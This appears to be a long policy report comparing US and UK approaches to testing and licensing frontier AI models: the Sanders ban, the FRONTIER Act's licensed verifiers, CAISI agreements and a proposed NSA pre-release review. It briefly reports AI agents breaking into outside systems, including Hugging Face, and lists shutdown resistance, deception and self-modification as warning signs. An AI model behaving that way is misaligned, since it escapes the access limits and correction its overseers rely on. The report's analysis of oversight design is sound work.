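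The sponsors have published more than one definition of the AI they want to ban. A summary from Sen. Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", including systems that someone could easily modify to do so. By 23 September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, the definition covered an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Both definitions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

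The change in wording could determine whether a model is legal. Suppose testers compare a model with people in 20 fields, and it does better in 8, equally well in 6 and worse in 6. The earlier wording would probably ban it, because it matches or exceeds people in 14 fields, which is likely a broad range. The later wording would allow it, since it exceeds them in only 8, which is not most. Defenders of statutory limits would point out that the sponsors made this change in public, where anyone could ask them to explain it.

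Neither wording identifies the people to compare the model with. A model might outperform an average adult in all 20 fields and a leading specialist in 3. Someone must also decide what counts as a field, because splitting mathematics into ten fields would help a model that is good at mathematics qualify. Testing whether a system could disempower humanity would be even harder. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers would have to look for warning signs, such as breaking into secure computers or continuing to run when a person tries to shut the system down. Crowell & Moring lists both signs among the bill's criteria for superintelligence.

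Accounts of how the bill treats warning signs also differ. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes self-modification as a sign that the authorities would watch for. A ban on any model that can deceive people would be very broad, and its scope would depend on how testers defined deception.

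A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would make most of these decisions. It would write the safety rules, receive companies' plans before development and approve models before release, with advice from a board of experts. It would also monitor models for dangerous capabilities and supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. An agency would therefore still choose the test. In a criminal trial, prosecutors would have to convince a jury that a model met the definition, so the department's judgement wouldn't be final. But a company waiting for approval would depend on that judgement long before any trial.

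The department would also control when the bill's pause ended. The pause would immediately halt work on AI systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the largest amount that *Legal Considerations* reported for leading models in 2024. Stan reports that it would end once the department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. An administration that opposed the pause could appoint compliant staff and issue weak rules, though it might have to persuade a court that the rules were clear. In March 2026, Sanders had proposed a moratorium that would be harder to end, in a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of AI data centres. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*, only a new statute could lift that moratorium, and it would have to do so expressly.

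The Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) that the superintelligence ban was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress of September 2026. Democrats won majorities in the November elections, but President Trump has said he wants to encourage superintelligence, and he could veto a ban. Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, reportedly plans another bill with a capability limit, which would prohibit models that can improve themselves until federal safeguards are in place.

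### What the legislature would still have chosen

Defenders of statutory limits can argue that the legislature still makes the decision that matters, even if an agency chooses the tests. If a statute bans systems that exceed human performance in most domains, officials may argue about which domains to count, but they can't approve a system that plainly beats people at nearly everything. Courts and voters can also check the agency's test against the statute's wording, which is much harder if the statute says only that AI must be "safe". Clear limits might also help the law survive a constitutional challenge to how much power Congress had delegated.

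The more precisely a legislature writes a limit, the more of the decision it makes itself. A limit such as "60% on this set of 300 questions" leaves officials almost no discretion but soon goes out of date, while "serious help" lasts longer but leaves them a great deal. A legislature could instead set the amount of help allowed, for example by banning any model that raises novices' success rate at relevant laboratory tasks by more than 10 percentage points. The agency could then replace an outdated test without deciding again how much risk to accept, and legislators would have to defend the 10-point limit.

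The agency's choice of tasks would still affect the result. On difficult tasks, 10% of novices might succeed without the model and 22% with it, and that 12-point increase would keep the model off the market. On easier tasks, the same model might raise success from 80% to 85%, and the company could release it. To keep control of the limit, the legislature would also have to specify how hard the tasks should be, perhaps by requiring that about one novice in ten can complete them without AI.

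## The case for leaving tests to developers and licensed verifiers

A legislature that specifies how hard the laboratory tasks should be has begun to design the test. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an alternative called "regulatory markets" in papers from 2019 and 2023. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators to bring them about. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The regulators compete on method, and the government can revoke the licence of any whose clients miss the targets.

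Supporters expect developers and licensed verifiers to produce better tests than a single agency could. If an agency requires one biology test, a flaw in that test affects every model on the market. If four licensed firms look for the same danger in different ways, a flaw in one firm's method affects only its clients, and officials can find the flaw by comparing the four firms' results. Private firms can also change their methods without rulemaking, and can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, favours the FRONTIER Act partly because it would use industry specialists' expertise and greater capacity.

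Competition could also weaken tests, because a developer may prefer the most lenient verifier. Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by checking outcomes. That could work for self-driving cars, which have enough accidents for officials to compare different regulators' clients, but AI catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose a careless verifier's clients have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a careful verifier's clients have a 0.5% chance. After ten years, the careless verifier still has an 82% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for the careful one. The government would therefore have to judge verifiers by their methods, which requires some of the expertise it hoped to hire them for.

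### Dean Ball's draft statute

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan, has drafted a federal statute that would leave even more to the companies. Under Ball's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (2025), developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI research over three years would publish their own safety frameworks. Each developer would choose its tests, its capability limits and the test results that would lead it to stop training or releasing a model.

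The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would enforce the duty to publish. Its rules could cover matters such as the format of the documents and when a modified model needs new tests, but the draft gives no agency an express power to set a capability limit. The government might still gain some influence over the tests, because the Commerce Department could issue voluntary guidance on evaluations and recognise outside evaluators, and the FTC could write that guidance into its rules.

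Ball relies on the courts to discourage weak frameworks. The draft's opening section argues that tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, suits a fast-changing technology better than "static regulations or licensure". A company that had set its limits carelessly would have to defend them to a jury, and its published framework would be evidence of what it knew. This gives companies a reason to update their tests without being ordered to. But a catastrophe could cost more than a company is worth, and the threat of a lawsuit deters a company less when it could not pay the damages.

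### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would combine company frameworks with licensed verifiers. Its safety provisions first appeared in a discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released the draft on 4 June. The Office of Rep. Trahan said that CAISI would license the verifiers, with $100 million a year authorised for its work from 2027 to 2029. Every frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to hire a verifier.

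The sponsors then divided the draft into separate bills. Crowell & Moring's June date for the FRONTIER Act fits the draft better than the bill, which Obernolte introduced as H.R. 9925 on 23 July, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) moves the licensing power from CAISI to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and adds emergency orders. It also sorts developers into three tiers:

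- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new model and tell Commerce about critical safety incidents within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, register with Commerce and pay an outside auditor to check every year that it follows the framework.
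- A very large frontier developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and safeguards are adequate.

A company needs a verifier only if it meets both the revenue and the spending conditions. A company that had spent $30 billion and earned $4 billion would not need one, however dangerous its models were.

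The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules through notice and comment. The rules would set minimum requirements for frameworks, govern the licensing of verifiers, and define which changes to a model or framework are large enough to trigger new duties. The 180-day deadline is at the fast end of the range Van Arsdale and Frazier gathered for ordinary rulemaking. The Under Secretary would then review the framework requirements at least once a year.

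These requirements may be weaker than they look. The Office of Rep. Trahan says frameworks must conform to them, but the section of the bill that requires developers to write a framework does not mention the requirements, and the bill's fines apply to violations of that section. A court might read a duty to conform into the bill, but the sponsors could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

### What a verifier would decide

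A verifier must judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, praises the bill for setting one public standard without fixing a testing method in statute. In Fathom's view, verifiers can keep improving their methods, and the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work proves inadequate.

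The standard requires verifiers to decide much more than which test to use. A hypothetical model might have expected benefits of $20 billion and some chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the attack would cost $10 trillion, so the benefits outweigh the risk only if the chance of an attack is below 0.2%. A verifier that estimates the chance at 0.1% would find the safeguards adequate, while one that estimates it at 0.5% would not. No current test can reliably measure such a small probability. Verifiers might also disagree about the value of a life or whether profits count as benefits.

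The rules could narrow these disagreements, since they must include minimum requirements for assessments. But if the Under Secretary prescribed how to estimate the probability and weigh the deaths, the government would be setting much of the limit itself, and the verifiers would have less to compete on.

To get a licence, a verifier must submit a plan that sets out its benchmarks, metrics and methods and how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary must find every part of the plan adequate, and must revoke the licence if technology makes the methods obsolete. The risk of losing its licence puts more pressure on a verifier to update its tests than permission alone would. The verifier may also be able to replace an outdated test before a new plan is approved, because it loses its licence for departing from the plan only if the departure materially impairs its work.

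The verifier reports at least every six months. If it learns that an earlier favourable finding is no longer valid, it has seven days to send a new report to the company and the Under Secretary. In the virology example, a verifier could report within a week that the written test was no longer adequate for a new model, while an agency that had put the test in a rule would still be drafting its proposal.

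It is less clear what happens after the verifier makes recommendations. The developer must describe what it has done or intends to do about them, and the verifier must give an opinion on whether that is enough. The bill fines developers for violations such as refusing access or failing to submit reports, but it lists no penalty for leaving an inadequate safeguard in place. Unless the rules made corrective action compulsory, a developer could publish an unfavorable assessment and release the model anyway, as long as the danger was not imminent. Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps early.

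The table shows who could change each layer of the law.

| Layer | Who may change it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Principle: benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Congress | A new statute |
| Coverage threshold | Under Secretary | By rule, and only upwards |
| Safety test | Developer for its own tests, verifier for its assessment | Federal minimum requirements and the verifier's licensed plan |
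| Capability limit | Developer, with the verifier judging whether it is adequate | The benefit-and-risk standard |
| Consequence | Congress sets the fines, and the Secretary of Commerce can halt a model | A halt requires an imminent catastrophic risk |

### Thresholds that can only rise

The ban on lowering the coverage thresholds conflicts with the bill's criteria for setting them. The Under Secretary must set each threshold at the level that best covers the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithms and hardware. Such advances are usually a reason to lower the compute threshold.

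Defenders can argue that the restriction protects small companies from a regulator that keeps expanding its reach. They could also point out that a higher threshold may make sense once the dangers of older models are well understood. The Under Secretary must review the thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for raising them or leaving them unchanged. Any increase would take effect at least 180 days after publication.

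### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce, not the Under Secretary or a verifier, would decide whether to halt a model. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a 45-day provisional order, followed by a 90-day final order.

The timetable is tight for the government as well. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from receiving the request to hold the hearing and decide. If both use all their time, the decision comes on day 40, leaving 5 days to issue the final order before the provisional one lapses. The Secretary can't then issue another provisional order against the same activity unless the facts are materially different. A developer that objects to a provisional order would usually have to wait for the final order before seeking court review, unless it had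 a constitutional claim.

The bill would give the government another way to influence the tests. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary would have to apply any relevant methods Commerce has published. These methods need not be regulations, so the Secretary might be able to change them without notice and comment. Reports to Congress every six months would have to list the changes. Developers would have good reason to run the published tests themselves, because a bad result could help justify an order to halt their model.

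Other federal officials, including the President, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through this procedure. That would rule out the kind of informal pressure ARI complains about, at least when officials cited such a risk as their reason.

### The bill's prospects

Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that, as of September 2026, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. He had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and she might advance her reworked version without him. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that her version would override only state laws less strict than the federal one, whereas the July text would override state duties on transparency, auditing and incident reporting more broadly. Her version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosures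 and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers by then, so the reworked version is probably a better guide to any future bill than the July text. But the reported changes keep the central idea of licensed verifiers.

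### California's voluntary system

California has already created a legal role for private verifiers. Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject in September 2026, according to CIO Dive, and both became law on 9 September (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026).

California's SB 813 takes effect in January 2027 and sets up a voluntary framework under the state's Government Operations Agency. The law sets requirements for verifiers' expertise, independence and methods, and working groups will help identify safety standards, according to Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The agency must certify verifiers by 1 January 2028, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission for AI standards and safety, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The analysis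 names Fathom as the bill's source. Fathom accepts no corporate donations, including from AI developers.

AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, CIO Dive reports. A 2025 version would also have let the public report auditor misconduct, and the Government Operations Agency expected that version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

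Because SB 813 is voluntary, a developer that expects a bad result can decline to take part. The law will still be useful, because it should show by 2028 how many organisations can meet a public standard of competence and independence. Both laws would probably remain in force under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, which overrides state duties on developers but not duties on the people who check them.

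### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation is a cautionary example of delegating safety checks. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' employees do much of its aircraft certification work. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed the employees who did this work at its plants, and the FAA supervised the arrangement.

While designing the 737 MAX, Boeing added software that could push the plane's nose down without the pilot's command. It later made the software about four times as powerful and extended it to lower speeds, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and faulty readings activated it before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A House committee reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on. The committee also cited a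 2016 Boeing survey in which nearly 40% of respondents said they had felt undue pressure.

The case counts most strongly against letting developers judge themselves, which Ball's draft would largely allow. The FRONTIER Act requires an outside organisation to do the judging and to show that it is independent of the industry. Managers at the developer could not block promotions for that organisation's staff, although the organisation could still lose the contract.

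But the FAA needed more than independence to find out that the software had changed. A verifier also depends on the developer for information, and AI companies change their models much more often than Boeing changes an aircraft. The FRONTIER Act gives verifiers access to the developer's records, staff and systems, and a developer that refuses can be fined up to $1 million a day. The developer would still usually be the first to know about a change and would have to recognise that it mattered, which Boeing's engineers did not do when they treated the stronger software as a modest revision.

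Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but in December 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf and created penalties for managers who interfere with their work. Defenders of private verification can cite this as evidence that a government can repair such a system, and that even an agency with decades of experience cannot do all the technical work itself.

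### Whether there are enough verifiers

ARI objects that no healthy market for verification exists. There would be few buyers, since Representative Franklin, a co-sponsor, describes the bill as aimed at a "handful" of companies (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). A verifier with two clients would lose about half its income if one of them left.

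Existing evaluators also depend on developers for more than fees. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI and did the analysis with a model from the same family as the ones involved in the attack, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR may well have reached the right conclusions, but few organisations could afford to repeat the work without OpenAI's help.

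The FRONTIER Act makes some allowance for the fact that no market for verifiers exists yet. Companies would have at least a year to hire a verifier after the Under Secretary licensed the first one able to take on a client. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number and independence of verifiers. But if no organisation qualified, the duty to hire one would never begin. If only one qualified, every very large developer would have to hire it, and the Under Secretary could hardly revoke its licence without leaving them all unable to comply.

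Funding is also a problem for the licensing office. The FRONTIER Act drops the June draft's $100 million a year, and its fees on developers cover only the cost of registration. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the only basis for the Under Secretary's post is a single line in the definitions. An office with few staff would struggle to tell whether a testing plan was rigorous or only looked that way.

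### Licensing, rotation and liability

Defenders reply that the law can create the market, because organisations will invest in testing once companies have to pay for it. A strict licence could then stop verifiers from competing by being lenient. The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and the developer failed to fix it. The Under Secretary can also order a new assessment to reproduce an earlier finding. If officials sometimes gave that work to a rival, each verifier would know that a competitor might check its results. This would partly make up for the shortage of actual catastrophes to learn from.

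Requiring developers to change verifiers periodically would make each verifier less dependent on any one client. US law makes accounting firms change the lead partner on a public company's audit every five years, and EU law generally makes large listed companies change the firm itself after ten. The FRONTIER Act has no such requirement, though the Under Secretary might be able to add one through the conflict-of-interest rules. A new verifier would have a reason to look for its predecessor's mistakes, but it would need months to learn how the developer's systems work and could miss a danger in that time. With only two or three qualified firms, the same firms could end up trading clients with each other.

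The government could instead assign verifiers to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. This would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. But it would also remove much of the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark's proposal relies on, so officials would have to reward good methods another way, such as giving the best verifiers more work.

Liability is the weakest part of the defence as the bill stands. Fathom wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes", but the FRONTIER Act protects them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. The only exception is for deaths and serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct, which the victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a model carried out a cyberattack that destroyed $5 billion of property but injured nobody, the owners could not sue the verifier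 even if it had lied in its report.

Defenders of this protection argue that without it, one large claim could bankrupt a small testing organisation, so few might enter the market or find an insurer. The developer, which has far more money, would remain open to lawsuits. But the bill could protect verifiers and preserve more of their incentive to be careful by making them liable for negligence up to a fixed amount and requiring them to carry insurance for it. Insurers, who would have to pay the claims, could then charge more to a verifier that kept using outdated tests.

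## The case for government testing without binding rules

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would have to write rules and license verifiers before anyone made the first official assessment. Government teams in Britain and the United States have tested frontier models since 2024 without any such law, and supporters of the fourth view want them to continue without one. They argue that officials learn more from a test when the result has no legal consequences, because the testers can change the test at will and the developer has little reason to hide anything.

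In the virology example, such a team could drop the written test the day after noticing that every new model scored above 95. It wouldn't have to publish a draft or respond to public comments, and developers would have few grounds to sue, because they never had to pass the old test to sell a model.

Agencies can also issue voluntary advice quickly. On 16 October 2026, about three months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, NIST and two security agencies published ten practices for preventing and handling such incidents, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. Existing US law treats a computer system as the target of a cybersecurity incident, but in these cases an AI system is the source. The agencies therefore defined a new kind of incident, in which an AI agent takes significant actions without instruction and compromises its operator's controls.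 They excluded actions that an attacker causes by feeding the agent hidden instructions. If that exclusion proves to be a mistake, they can publish a new edition.

However, regulators with binding powers can sometimes move just as fast. Bank regulators began acting on the risk of AI-driven cyberattacks months before the White House reached a voluntary agreement with AI companies in September 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. The European Central Bank already supervised the largest eurozone banks, so it was able to give them until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves.

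### CAISI's agreements and what companies share

Suppose a model raises novices' success rate by 8 percentage points with ordinary prompts, and by 14 with an elicitation method that only its developer knows. If the law barred the release of any model with an increase above 10 points, an engineer who told the government about the method would keep the company's product off the market. The engineer could share the method if the result had no legal consequences, and the government would then learn the true figure.

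CAISI's agreements rely on this kind of openness. Anthropic and OpenAI made the first two in August 2024, and CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026. NIST reported then that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

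Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with weakened or missing safeguards, so testers can measure what a model can do. Testing the finished product might mostly measure how often it refuses. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities. NIST also says the agreements leave room to respond quickly as AI advances, so CAISI should not need a new contract for every new test.

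The weakness of this approach is that a company can decline to sign. Meta was not among the five companies in these announcements. A company can also withhold its most worrying model while sharing the others, and CAISI has no legal power to demand it.

Openness is also possible in a system with penalties. American pilots can report their own mistakes to a confidential programme run by NASA, and the Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Pilots value the waiver because the regulator could otherwise suspend their licences. An AI law could likewise protect companies that disclose a problem promptly and punish those that conceal one.

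### Tests that rely on secrets

Government testers know things that private verifiers don't. An intelligence agency may know of unpatched software flaws or of methods that foreign hackers use. It could build a test from 50 such flaws and count how many a model finds. Publishing the test would help attackers. Developers might also train models on the published test, deliberately or by accident, which would make later scores meaningless.

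President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), uses this advantage by directing several agencies to develop and maintain a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies can therefore change both the test and the coverage threshold without publishing either. The process measures only cyber capabilities, so a model whose only dangerous skills were biological would not qualify.

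The order also told the agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose the trusted partners that will receive it early to strengthen their defences. The government has access for up to 30 days, before the partners receive the model. The public release may therefore come considerably later, which gives defenders time to fix flaws that the model finds.

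Trump had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May but postponed it, reportedly after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology figures, according to Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026). The order he signed states that its section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) argues that private companies lead the world in AI and that the government should work with them to deploy the best and safest technology quickly.

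Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline. But *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right called for its release. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that mostly large companies had read it. Open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use, had largely missed the preview.

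The reasons for classifying a test don't apply to the whole framework. The government could keep the 50 software flaws secret and still publish how a developer applies, how long each step takes and who makes the decision. The order requires a classified benchmarking process but not a secret framework. A small company that can't read the procedure is less able to prepare for it than a large rival that helped write it.

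### Whether the government is holding back models

ARI claims that the administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". Independent reporting supports "unspecified criteria" well but "regularly" less well.

The clearest case began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards against use for hacking. Three days later, officials phoned the company and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models, according to an Axios account in Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. They cited a national security threat but gave no details. That afternoon, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, including its own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company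 shut off both models for everyone.

The administration has given two explanations for the export controls. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior official also blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities.

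Neither explanation identifies a test that the models failed. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Bloomberg also saw the letter and found no explanation in it of why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believes that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but it says the method exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to its competitors would halt practically all new releases. Outsiders cannot check that claim because the government has not published the standard.

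The case is also a recall, which is different from preventing a release. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that on 26 June the government let some US companies use Mythos and OpenAI gave a new model a limited release. If officials had requested OpenAI's limits, that would be a second case within a month. Two cases would still be weak evidence of a regular practice, although private pressure on companies may leave little public record.

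The June recall also weakens the argument that companies can share freely because they face no penalty for doing so. According to a person close to Anthropic, the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. If so, that approval protected the company for three days. The June order creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so even a developer that cooperates fully has no legal assurance that the government will let it keep selling its model.

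The order's exclusion of licences did not prevent this either, because it applies only to powers under that section. Ten days after Trump signed the order, Lutnick demanded a licence under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power over emerging technologies. Other experts doubted that it applied, since customers normally use an AI model remotely and the export rules do not control remote access.

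Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that the framework did not yet exist in June, and that with an agreed procedure, officials and engineers might have dealt with the weakness privately. They can also argue that under any system people may discover a dangerous weakness after release, so a binding law would need emergency powers too. But both the FRONTIER Act and ARI's blueprint limit how long an emergency order can last and provide for court review, whereas Lutnick's licence requirement was to remain "until further notice".

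### The White House accord

Trump and six technology companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into outside systems during testing that summer. PYMNTS reports that the accord has no penalties and does not require companies to publish their audit results.

US officials and the companies that signed the AI accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met on 3 December and set dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

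- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety and announce how it will introduce internal controls. These should include checks that models do not access computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim to" have an independent committee of its board review whether it is complying with the accord.

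If the companies meet these dates, they will have auditors about three months after signing, which is faster than almost any rulemaking. The accord also includes Meta, which was not part of CAISI's announced agreements.

But the accord leaves more to companies than Ball's draft statute, which would at least give the FTC a duty to enforce. Under the accord, a company can set a lenient standard, pass an audit against it and keep the report private. The public would learn that the company had hired an auditor, but not necessarily what the auditor found.

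### What happens when the government changes

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave the Commerce Department broader power to update than SB 1047 would have given California's agency. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that Commerce could choose the technical conditions for reporting, so it could have replaced compute with another measure.

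Commerce never finished its first set of conditions. In September 2024 it proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports, but the rule was not final when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The mandate had lasted less than 15 months, all of it under the order's temporary compute thresholds. Trump did not need a vote in Congress to revoke the order, and a later president could revoke his June 2026 order just as easily.

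The voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in August 2024 proved more durable and survived the change of president. The CHRO Association observed that the government's testing plans of May 2026 matched much of what Trump had rescinded. This helps the case for informal testing, since a new administration may keep an arrangement that both sides find useful. However, the agreements survived because the new administration wanted them, and no law would have required CAISI to continue testing if the administration had lost interest.

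Because no statute establishes CAISI, officials can also change the testing body itself. Lutnick rebranded the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. By November 2026, the body had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. If a testing body stops publishing, outsiders can't tell whether its tests have become stricter or looser.

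UK AISI has about eight times CAISI's annual budget but no more power to make developers hand over a model. It belongs to a government department, so ministers can change its remit without legislation, as they did in February 2025 when they renamed it and focused its work on security. It also depends on companies' goodwill. Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading developers had not yet given it access to models before release, although it and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 before release later that year.

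The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. In September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was still calling for an AI bill. A bill could leave UK AISI free to change its tests. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to examine models before release, let its staff decide the tests, and give someone else the power to block a model. The institute would then no longer need developers to invite it, although they might volunteer less once they had to cooperate.

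### The American AI Security Act

The American AI Security Act, a federal bill, would make access compulsory in the United States and give the testers considerable influence over release. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced it on 10 November 2026, according to MeriTalk. Gottheimer had announced the bill in September, when New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* described its main terms.

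The Commerce Department would write regulations for covered models in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. Developers would then have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. They would also hand over information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would check whether the model could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, a wider review than the June order provides for.

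Each review would last 30 days, and the government could extend it once by another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before deployment. If the NSA advised a company to block all requests about a certain kind of virus, for example, the company would normally have to do it or keep the model off the market. The NSA could in effect set capability limits model by model, without first issuing a regulation with a general limit.

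Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. Under his bill, the NSA could use classified knowledge, which is one of the main advantages of informal testing. But developers would have more reason to hide what their models can do, because a bad result could delay a release. Access to developers' safety tests would help the NSA discover some of these hidden capabilities, but the agency could miss a method that an engineer had never written down.

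If the government did not finish its review in time, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from an agency that delays for months and put pressure on the NSA to hire enough testers. But a shortage of testers could then let a dangerous model through.

Suppose the NSA can run three reviews at once and each takes the full 30 days. It could then finish about 36 a year. If five developers each submit one new or substantially modified model a month, the NSA would receive 60 a year, and about 24 of them could reach the public without a completed review. Extensions would make the backlog worse, because a 60-day review occupies a team for twice as long. Commerce could reduce the number of reviews by defining "substantially modified" narrowly, but then more changes would go untested.

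Congress has changed such a default before. Under a 1976 law on toxic substances, a company could usually start making a new chemical if the Environmental Protection Agency had not acted within 90 days. In 2016 Congress required the agency to rule on the chemical's risks before production could start. The same rule for AI would keep untested models from the public, but it would also let a slow or hostile agency block a product by doing nothing. As a compromise, the developer could release an unreviewed model only to trusted partners, such as companies that repair software flaws, until the NSA had finished its review.

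## Whether United States law allows the delegation

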